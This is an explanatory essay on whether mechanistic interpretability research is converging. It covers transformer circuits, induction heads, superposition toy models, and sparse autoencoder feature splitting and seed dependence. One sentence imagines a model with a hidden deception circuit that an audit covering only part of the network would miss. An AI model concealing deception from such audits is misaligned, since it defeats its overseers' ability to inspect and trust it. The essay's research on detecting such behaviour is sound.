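# Is mechanistic interpretability converging, or finding ever more complexity in models?

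## What would count as convergence?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output, by breaking the network into pieces a person can understand. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a model's training, but they do not write the procedures it learns to use. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good, and nobody needs to know why the final numbers work. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the researcher's job to that of a programmer who has only a compiled program and tries to recover readable source code.

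Researchers disagree about whether that job is getting nearer to completion. A 2026 guide for lay readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes the mood as excited in 2023, confused in 2024 and 2025, when findings that had looked precise turned out to be vague, and then excited again. Mood is poor evidence of progress, so a better judgment requires a rough idea of how these models work and a standard that does not shift with each new result.

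### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

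Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, mixes information from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a table of weights to get values for a large set of hidden units, called neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each value (in the original design, negative values become zero) and multiplies the results by a second table to get a list as long as the original, which it adds back to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

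If h is the stream that enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_out = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split a model's computation into the contributions of individual parts.

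A network's weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Interpretability research uses both but has focused mostly on activations.

Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Such a model cannot move information between tokens, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Full-sized models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers, still contain this direct path, and their layers add to its output.

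### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally, such as "the current word is *blue*." In the simplest case, a single neuron activates strongly wherever the word "blue" occurs and stays near zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation pushes the output toward or away from blue things. Barez and colleagues require evidence both that the activation tracks the concept and that changing it changes the model's behavior before anyone says the neuron represents blue. Many neurons fail this test because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. On that view, a feature is a pattern across many neurons.

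A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular computation. The standard small example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and should predict C. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C now contains the information that B came before it. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, operates at the final B. It gives high weight to any position preceded by B, in this case the position of C, and raises the score for C as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Induction heads did not develop in single-layer models, as one would expect if the second head depends on the first.

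Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output, to see what changes. For example, researchers might replace the induction head's output with its average over many texts. If the model then stops continuing repeated sequences correctly, the head was necessary for the behavior. The reverse experiment leaves the circuit alone and replaces everything outside it; if the behavior remains, the circuit was sufficient. These ablations support the induction explanation in the small attention-only models. In larger models, according to Barez and colleagues, the mechanism becomes more complex while the core principle remains the same, so whether this counts as convergence depends largely on whether the added complexity or the shared principle is given more weight.

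### Explaining everything, or something

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering as three steps: divide the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or the researchers divided the network in the wrong places. Ideally, the first step would carve the network "at its joints", but nobody knows in advance where those joints are, and human intuition is an unreliable guide. For example, a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits as a person might, and researchers understood the method only afterwards.

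The three steps can apply to a single behavior or to the whole network. Full reverse engineering aims to explain all of a model's computation in understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was for years the main long-term aim of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which has recently turned toward nearer-term safety work. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the full aim but admits that it has no watertight definition. Gao proposes to measure progress by testing whether activations simulated from written explanations can replace a model's own without making the model worse, and whether the circuits are necessary and sufficient. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised, so the field uses weaker tests and tries to work up to the stronger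 ones.

Explaining a selected behavior requires much less than explaining the whole network. Researchers choose a behavior, collect prompts that bring it out, and look for a set of components that reproduces the model's performance on those prompts. Even excellent work of this kind can leave most of the network unexamined. This matters most when researchers claim that something is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit may be in the other 70%.

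The two aims might still meet. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, a founder of the field, compared understanding a whole network to reverse engineering the Linux kernel with no prior knowledge of it. He suggested understanding portions of a network and gradually enlarging them, which works only if the portions join up.

### Three yardsticks

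Convergence here means that findings converge, as when researchers keep finding the same parts inside models. Barez and colleagues conclude that the field has split into six research orientations instead of settling on one approach. But researchers could keep finding the same parts while pursuing different aims, or keep needing new ones even if they all agreed on an approach.

The most direct sign of convergence is that the parts and mechanisms that explain one model turn up again in the next. The catalogue of known mechanisms would then grow quickly at first and slowly later. If complexity keeps growing, each new model or task needs a new catalogue, and researchers learn little about a model's successor even from a complete account of the model. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that different models arrive at the same algorithms, perhaps encoded differently,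 from strong universality, the claim that the internal representations themselves approach a common form. Weak universality would still be valuable because researchers would know what to look for, though they would have to search each model afresh. Strong universality would let them reuse much of the detailed work. Either claim is easy to overstate, because researchers can give two components the same name when the likeness is only superficial.

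Another test is how the resources needed to explain a fixed share of a model change as models grow. Under convergence, they fall or at least stay manageable. Under growing complexity, they rise faster than anyone can supply them. Olah (2023), in a note on the field's long-term goals, identified scalability as the next challenge after superposition. Training one current kind of sparse stand-in, which imitates a model's MLP computations across layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model of nine billion parameters, and Barez and colleagues consider it infeasible for the largest models. A single figure is weak evidence of a trend, however. Comparisons also have to hold the level of detail fixed. Probes, which are small classifiers that test whether some piece of information is present in the activations, need little compute at almost any model size, but they reveal little about how the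 model uses the information.

Coverage, the share of a model's behavior that explanations predict, is the hardest of the three to measure. Sharkey and colleagues set a high standard. They say that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The usual measurements fall short of that. One of them, loss recovery, is based on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 7.0 with one layer's output ablated, and 3.4 with a stand-in replacing that layer. The stand-in eliminates (7.0 − 3.4) / (7.0 − 3.0), or 90%, of the increase caused by the ablation. If the ablation had raised the loss to 11.0 instead, the same stand-in would have scored 95%. Another measure counts the share of prompts on which ablating the identified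 components changes the result by more than some threshold. A component can exceed that threshold on every prompt and still account for only a small part of the model's behavior.

With those cautions, convergence would mean that coverage rises under tests that are at least as strict as before, and on prompts that weren't chosen for being easy to explain. Signs of growing complexity would be an unexplained remainder that persists, or high scores only on chosen examples. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often report selected cases and omit failures and coverage statistics, which makes this standard harder to apply.

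Different measures of convergence can give conflicting results. For example, researchers might find the same few mechanisms in every model only because their tools detect no others. Reuse would then look high while coverage stayed low.

### Detail, kinds of mechanism, and the effects of method

A model can contain an enormous amount of detail but use very few kinds of mechanism. The transformer with no layers is the extreme case. It only scores each possible next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that still produces scores for 2.5 billion ordered pairs, more than anyone could hold in mind.

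A commenter on Gao's essay argues that reality is very detailed, that models inherit much of that detail, and that no human can hold it all in mind. Perhaps a person only needs to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. The commenter replies that a perfect answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn it. This seems right as an objection to one person understanding a model completely, but it doesn't settle whether models use only a few kinds of mechanism. Elhage and colleagues started with tiny models in the hope of finding simple patterns that carry over to large ones, and Gao still expects that rigorous work on small models might reveal such patterns. If it does, much of the remaining detail only has to be stored and searched, though there could still be hidden exceptions. If every behavior instead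 needs its own kind of mechanism, the detail can't be reduced this way.

Complexity can also come from the method. Many current techniques train a second network to stand in for the original, most often a sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few units drawn from a large set. Researchers then study those units instead of the original network. Barez and colleagues warn that the stand-in may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, because two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms. The stand-in can also make the model look too simple, by reaching the right output in a simpler way than the model does. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that much of the apparent complexity came from weak tools and from flaws in the architecture of the early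 models that researchers studied.

Repeating the analysis from a different random starting point is a partial check. If the two runs return different parts, the choice of parts depends partly on the method, although both lists could be correct but incomplete. Agreement makes the result more credible, but both runs share the same assumptions and may share the same mistake.

Explanations can change a lot even without a stand-in. Barez and colleagues recount the study of small networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining elements, such as clock arithmetic. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm with one branch of group theory. In 2024 Stander and colleagues called that account incomplete and proposed another based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete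 and gave a broader one that includes them. One can read this as convergence, since the latest account builds on the earlier two. It is also a warning, because both earlier accounts rested on careful work and the networks were far simpler than any language model.

The test for convergence is therefore to count the distinct kinds of mechanism needed to predict a fixed share of a model's behavior, excluding complexity that the methods introduce, and see whether that count levels off or keeps rising as models grow.

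## Why did researchers conclude that neurons are tangled?

The easiest way to catalogue a network's parts would be to list its neurons, and for some years that seemed a reasonable place to start. Barez and colleagues trace the discovery of neurons that people could interpret back to well before 2020. In the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected language networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although nobody had trained the networks to do so.

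*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made a much more ambitious case. After thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, the researchers believed that the typical neuron was understandable. Their best example was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. When the researchers generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the images were full of curves. When they rotated photographs that activated it, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation took over.

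The weights made sense too. Each detector adds up signals from simpler curve detectors along the arc and subtracts signals from those with the opposite orientation. The team set weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. They also found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They wrote that if features in general recurred across models, one could imagine a periodic table of visual features. They admitted that their evidence was anecdotal and covered only a couple of simple features.

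### The cat, the car and the dogs

The same essay also described polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Generated images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting something cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

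A second example suggested a reason for the mixing. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the team found no equally pure car neuron, and the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector, the mixing didn't look like a failure to tell cars from dogs. The team thought it saved a neuron, since cars and dogs rarely appear together and a later layer can still distinguish them. They called this superposition. The example was a single circuit in a single network, and Cammarata, who helped find it, argued in 2026 that the team had misread it.

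### Ratings of language-model neurons

Neurons looked more tangled in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One author also rated a sample of neurons mixed with units from a dictionary the team had trained, without knowing which were which. The rater read text that activated each neuron weakly as well as strongly, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing if one reads only the strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about what it responded to.

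This was one person's judgment of a total of 162 neurons and dictionary units, but an automated check pointed to the same conclusion. The team gave the language model Claude a written explanation of each neuron and asked which tokens the neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The other well-known rating covered far more neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.15, according to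 *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the interpretable share at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure.

The low scores may partly reflect the explainer rather than the neurons, since scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Explanations written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for, or behave in a way that no short sentence describes. Even the better scores may have been too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons respond to all and only the text that their explanations describe, and found high error rates even among the highest-scoring explanations. The scores are therefore good evidence that nobody could interpret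 most neurons with the tools of 2023, but researchers needed a theory to support the further claim that neurons are mixtures of simpler things.

### The toy model

That theory already existed. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to see exactly how features overlap. They invented the features themselves, so they knew what the true features were, which nobody knows for a real model.

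Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights whose i-th column, W_i, is the direction the network uses for feature i. To read feature i back, the network measures how far h points along W_i and adds a constant from the list b. The ReLU function then turns negative results into zero. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product W_i · W_j, which is how much feature j leaks into the reading of feature i. Researchers call this leakage "interference".

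Training minimizes an error in which some features matter more than others:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

I_i is the importance of feature i. Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is keep the m most important features and drop the rest, because the interference from an extra feature always costs at least as much as the feature is worth. The ReLU changes this, but only when features are rare. One can see why by sorting the inputs by how many features are present:

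L = (1−S)ⁿ L_n + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + Sⁿ L_0

L_k measures the error on inputs with exactly k features present. As S approaches 1, L_0 and L_1 carry nearly all the weight, so interference between features that are present together hardly matters. When only one feature is present, negative interference adds no error because the ReLU sets it to zero.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With W = [1, −1], the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This works when only one feature is present, but when both are present at full strength, h is zero and the network detects neither. The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and ignore the other. Elhage and colleagues found that the best choice switches abruptly between these two solutions as the features' rarity and importance change, which they compared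 to a phase change in physics.

### Five features in two dimensions

In their best-known example, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance. When the features are always present, the network puts the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

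The interference is easy to compute for a regular pentagon with directions of length 1 and b = 0. Neighboring directions are 72° apart, and cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The others are 144° apart, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the five readings are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) before the ReLU, and

(1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31) after it.

The network recovers feature 1 but also wrongly outputs about 0.31 for each of its two neighbors, for a squared error of 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Suppose all five features matter equally and appear one at a time. Giving two features a dimension each produces no error for those two and an error of 1 for each of the three ignored, an average of 0.60. Using two opposite pairs produces no error for four features and an error of 1 for the fifth, an average of 0.20. The pentagon therefore has the lowest average error, though only by about 0.01.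 Trained networks improve on it by using a slightly negative b, which reduces the false outputs, and longer directions to compensate.

Errors arise when features coincide. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The network's readout is then 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two features that are present. No other readout could distinguish this case from feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, because both produce the same two numbers. Two or more features coincide on about 2% of inputs if each is present 5% of the time, and on 81% if each is present half the time.

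Elhage and colleagues also defined the share of a dimension that a feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² ≈ 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. In runs with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, each of which corresponds to a geometric figure. The researchers suspected that this regularity was partly specific to the toy model. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) supports this suspicion, since it found that the figures depended on how many features competed for space and how long training lasted.

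### How many directions fit

In d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d, so two-dimensional examples understate how many can fit. The dot product of two random directions is a sum of d small terms, about half of them negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, and the chance that its size exceeds a tolerance ε is at most about 2e^(−dε²/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, one can choose roughly e^(dε²/4) directions at random before expecting even one pair to overlap by more than ε.

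With ε = 0.2, which allows angles between about 78° and 102°, this estimate gives 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, 485 million in 2,000 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ in 4,000. Doubling the dimension squares the number of directions. A network can't use all of them freely, though, because small overlaps add up when many features are present. With 100 features present in 1,000 dimensions, the combined interference on any one reading is typically around 0.3, about the same as between two neighboring features in the pentagon.

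### Storing features and computing with them

So far the network only stores features and reads them back, but a real layer has to compute something new from them. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The natural method needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing. Each neuron served a single feature when features were common, but once they were rare enough, neurons served several at once and the network computed usable approximations for more features than it had neurons.

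Part of the method was for features to share neurons unevenly. In one pattern, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If A = 1 and B = 0, the neuron's value is 2, so it writes the correct 1 to A's output but a badly wrong 4 to B's. If A = 0 and B = −1, its value is ½, so it writes the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. A second neuron pushes B's output far down whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU removes the negative value that remains. The method works, but someone who read only the first neuron's weights would be badly misled.

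A simple construction shows that a layer can compute many more things than it has neurons. It uses 10,000 neurons and 10,000 features, each either present or absent. Each feature connects to a random tenth of the neurons, and each neuron outputs the number of its features that are present, minus one, or zero if that is negative. Any two features share about 100 neurons. All 100 fire if both features are present, but only about ten fire if just one of them is present together with some unrelated feature. The average output of the shared neurons is therefore a usable test of whether both features are present. This works for each of the roughly 50 million pairs, provided that few features are present at once.

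But a layer can compute with far fewer features than it can store. Suppose a layer has to turn each of M features into a different one, following an arbitrary list, with all the directions fixed beforehand. There are M! such lists, so the weights need about M log₂ M bits to specify one. A 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights at 16 bits each has 256 million bits, enough for slightly over ten million features, compared with the 10¹⁷ directions available for storage. Doubling the width squares the number of directions but only quadruples the number of weights. This limit on how much computation a layer can contain is mildly good news for anyone who hopes to explain a whole model.

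The connections between features overlap as well. If five features in two dimensions feed another five in two dimensions, there are 25 possible connections but only four weights. Anthropic showed that the interference between two connections is the product of the overlaps at their two ends. If the features are neighbors at both ends, the interference is 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.1. An apparent connection between two features may therefore be partly or wholly interference from other connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to moving from explaining what a model does on one prompt to explaining the model in general.

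### From toys to estimates of difficulty

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Some evidence came in 2023, when *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported that many neurons in the early layers of language models each respond to many unrelated word sequences, and that particular combinations of these neurons represent particular features, as superposition predicts. In the middle layers, it found neurons that each seemed to represent one thing, such as whether the text is Python code. The paper concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest, but it based this conclusion partly on the toy models.

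Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with four equally likely contexts, each followed by its own token, and a single neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but otherwise has three equally likely tokens to choose from, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

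Still, most of the field took superposition as the leading explanation, and it made the problem look harder in two ways. First, there could be far more parts to explain than there were neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real network approximates a much larger, sparser one with a separate neuron for every feature. To explain the real network, researchers would have to explain this hypothetical one, and nobody knew its size. Language models contain information about people whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens, so the list of rare features could be very long.

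The other difficulty was that researchers could no longer study the network directly. They might have avoided this by training models without superposition. In toy models, penalizing hidden activations was enough to remove it, though this raised the loss. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic, for the reason the four-context example illustrates. They concluded that changing the architecture would not make language models fully readable, and used dictionaries to find the features instead.

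Researchers have to choose the size of a dictionary. In May 2023, Anthropic's team conceded that they did not really know what a feature was and had no established way to tell whether a dictionary had found all the features or had split a true one into several.

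## Does a larger dictionary find new features or divide old ones?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or dictionaries, to recover the features that superposition hides. If a dictionary's units, called latents, match the model's own features, they form the catalogue of features that researchers could not get from neurons. But researchers choose the number of latents before training, so it matters how the latents change when that number increases.

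### How a sparse autoencoder works

The input is an activation x, such as the residual stream at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each of F latents:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

Here e_i is a direction learned in training and c_i is a constant. A negative c_i acts as a threshold, since x then has to point far enough along e_i before latent i fires at all. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the latents that fired, each multiplied by its strength:

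x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

The direction d_i is what latent i contributes to the reconstruction, and b is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts all of these to minimize, on average over many tokens,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on how much the latents fire, and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser description. Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many latents as x has entries could copy x perfectly, using one latent for the positive part of each entry and one for the negative part, and we would learn nothing from the result. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length of d_i in the penalty, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. A popular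 alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token.

The SAE's loss has no term for meaning or for what the model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues therefore used the model's output to check their descriptions of latents. If switching a latent off changes the output in the way its description predicts, that is separate evidence for the description, because the SAE was not trained on the output.

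The loss also doesn't determine F, the dictionary size. Computing resources are one limit on it. A dictionary with 100 times as many latents as a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 20 billion parameters.

### From 512 latents to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. In a blind rating for interpretability, the median latent scored 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

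The researchers also noticed that latents came in families, which gained members as the dictionary grew. Their standard example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64 text, the dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encodes readable text.

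They called this feature splitting. In the base64 case, the finer latents reflect something the model really does. The tokenizer usually merges two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is almost never followed by another digit. The latent for digits therefore raises the scores of digits as the next token much less than the latent for letters does. Other splits look less natural. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

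Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters with similar effects on the output, and a smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with one broader latent. If so, a small dictionary would summarize a large one, and the exact size would matter less than one might fear. They were not sure of this, and acknowledged that some features might be continuous, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

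Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents trained on the residual stream midway through the model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images, and when the researchers held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Latents split here too, and one for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But a group of latents about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries had no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so the extra latents were not all subdivisions.

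The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. To find out why some concepts got their own latent and others didn't, the researchers compared how often concepts appeared in text with whether each dictionary had a latent for them. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, including chemical elements and animals. The relationship between frequency and presence was nearly the same in all three dictionaries once they adjusted for the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once on a sample of ten million tokens. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

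About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left some 12 million live ones. The threshold frequency for a concept to have its own latent was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues expected the training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents times data, so going from 12 million to a billion would take roughly 7,000 times the compute. That makes a dictionary with a latent for every concept hard to build. It is less of an obstacle to describing what the model represents, because a concept without its own latent can still appear as a combination of latents. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

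### Sorting new latents from divided ones

The examples from Claude include both new latents and divided ones, but they don't show how many of each a larger dictionary adds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They were testing whether SAEs could find a canonical list of units, meaning one that is unique and complete, and whose units can't be divided further.

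Their method, SAE stitching, takes a latent from a larger dictionary and adds its contribution to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the sum now counts it twice. In that case, the researchers replace the old latents with their finer counterparts. They could not test every combination, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and the researchers counted these as new.

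One study compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Between the dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, it counted 657 new latents. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher.

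The other 879 latents cover what 768 latents covered in the smaller dictionary, so by this count, most of the latents added at this step are new. The split is more even when measured by reconstruction error. Adding all the new latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, while the larger dictionary's error is 18% lower, so nearly half of the improvement came from dividing or rearranging what the smaller dictionary already covered. These dictionaries are very small, and the count depends on the cutoff. For a second model, Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found that a cutoff of 0.4 worked better.

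Stitching is therefore evidence that at least the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. It also revealed some latents in the larger dictionaries that simple splitting can't explain, because each closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if training had combined them.

### Latents made of other latents

The sparsity penalty can produce such combinations by itself. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes as six separate features. Suppose the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with six latents, one per feature, reconstructs a blue square exactly by firing the blue and square latents at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination. Its blue-square latent has the direction (blue + square)/√2, which has length 1, so it must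 fire at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so training favors the nine combinations because their penalty is lower, even though the model has only six features.

To find out whether real latents are combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 "meta-latents", of which about four were active for each latent. The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

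The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from the ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

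This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries are often divisible. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of the Einstein latent's direction may not come from these parts. We also have no particular reason to think the parts are basic, because the researchers chose the number of meta-latents, just as they chose the size of the original dictionary, and a different number could well give different parts.

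### The same data with a different seed

Uniqueness is easier to test, because one can keep the dictionary size fixed and change only the SAE's random initialization. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one run with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

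For an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared across runs, compared with 30% of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Over nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero. Runs were more alike with longer training and less alike with larger dictionaries.

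The unshared latents got worse explanations on average, but many were still readable. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Any single run is therefore likely to miss some readable latents that another run would find.

Leask and colleagues had found a much higher overlap, with 94% of latents matching between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. The type of SAE probably explains part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs, and they found more overlap between SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation strength. They also noted that earlier reports of overlap above 90% came from smaller dictionaries.

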